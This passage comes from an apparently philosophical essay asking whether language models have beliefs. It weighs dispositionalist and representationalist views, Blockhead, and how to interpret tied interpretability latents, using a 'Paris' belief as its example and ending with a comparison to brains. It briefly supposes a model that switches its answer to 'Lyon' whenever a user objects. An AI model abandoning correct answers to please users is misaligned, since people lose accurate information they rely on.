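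Geng and colleagues applied this approach to language models. They asked models about moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which kind of utensils to use. After the models debated the topic or read about it, the researchers repeated the questions and choices. Both the models' stated views and their choices had shifted significantly. This finding is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust a model in a long conversation, whether or not the model has beliefs.

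This suggests that researchers should work out which behavior a belief about Paris should explain before they compare latents. A researcher who tested the model only on quiz questions would have no reason to prefer a broad latent to a narrow one, because the difference between them might appear only when the model plans a trip.

### What behavior leaves out

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend representationalism, the view that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to an inner representation of it. They object that dispositions need an explanation, which representations provide. The driver in the bridge example had stored the information from the email but didn't retrieve it in time. Another driver might never have stored it. Calling both drivers partial believers hides the fact that they failed for different reasons.

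Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that experiments can show what someone has stored. They predict that a person who has stored only the fact that there are eight planets will confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, because the second judgment requires an inference. Response times would be less useful with a language model, which does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. Researchers could instead find the earliest layer at which they can read the answer from the model's activations.

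A related objection comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. Millière and Buckner describe Block's imagined machine, Blockhead, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant database of possible exchanges. It would converse as well as a person, but many people would deny that it believes anything, which suggests that belief depends partly on how a system produces its behavior. Language models do not literally work this way, since they can memorize only a limited amount and they produce text that was not in their training data.

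Schwitzgebel answers that once we know all of someone's dispositions, asking what they really believe adds nothing. This seems too strong, because we would still want to know whether the driver forgot the email or never took it in. But a dispositionalist can agree that the difference matters without calling either inner state the belief. Representationalists also can't simply assume that a language model stores one representation for each belief. If several candidates really are tied, we can't say which one the model has stored.

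### What could a researcher report?

Suppose a researcher removes the broad Paris latent, and the model can no longer name the French capital or find a hotel there. The researcher wants to say this is the latent for the model's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Which response they accept determines what they can justifiably claim.

| Response | Does the model have the belief? | What the researcher can say about the latent |
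|---|---|---|
| No single occupant, so no belief | No | It affects what the model does with questions about the French capital |
| A real belief with no definite occupant | Yes, if every acceptable candidate fits well enough | It is one acceptable candidate for the belief |
| One occupant for each purpose | Yes, at least relative to a stated purpose | It fits the role best for predicting these particular effects |
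| The whole system as the occupant | Yes, as part of a larger system of belief | It carries some of the information in that system |
| Belief without an occupant | Yes, if the model's dispositions fit closely enough | It helps to produce the behavior that we explain by the belief |

So if there is a tie, none of the five responses lets the researcher claim without qualification to have found the latent for the belief. The researcher also needs different evidence for the two columns. An equally good candidate in another dictionary weakens the claim to have found the belief, but not the claim that the model has it. If the model changes its answer to "Lyon" whenever a user objects, that is some evidence that it doesn't have the belief, but the latent still has the effects the researcher measured.

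### Do brains have the same problem?

Brains have at least a mild version of the problem. Lewis expects us to learn eventually which pattern of neural activity fills each mental role in people. But if a pattern across a million neurons fills the role of a belief, the same pattern minus one neuron probably fills it about equally well. These candidates are like the candidates for Tibbles, and supervaluation handles them easily.

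Brains may also have the harder version of the problem, in which the candidates divide up the activity at different levels of detail, but this is less clear. Neuroscientists can describe activity in single cells, groups of cells or whole regions, and more than one of these descriptions might fit the role of a belief. If so, the strict rule would mean people have no beliefs. Most of us would rather reject the rule, and we would then have no good reason to apply it to language models.

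The comparison doesn't show that language models have beliefs, though. We were sure that people have beliefs long before anyone knew about neurons, so not knowing which neural state is a belief gives us little reason to doubt that there is one. We aren't as sure that language models have beliefs.

A neuroscientist with two equally good candidates can hope that better recordings will decide between them. Researchers studying a language model can't, because they already have every weight and activation. New experiments might still decide between the candidates, including swaps between split latents, which nobody seems to have tried.
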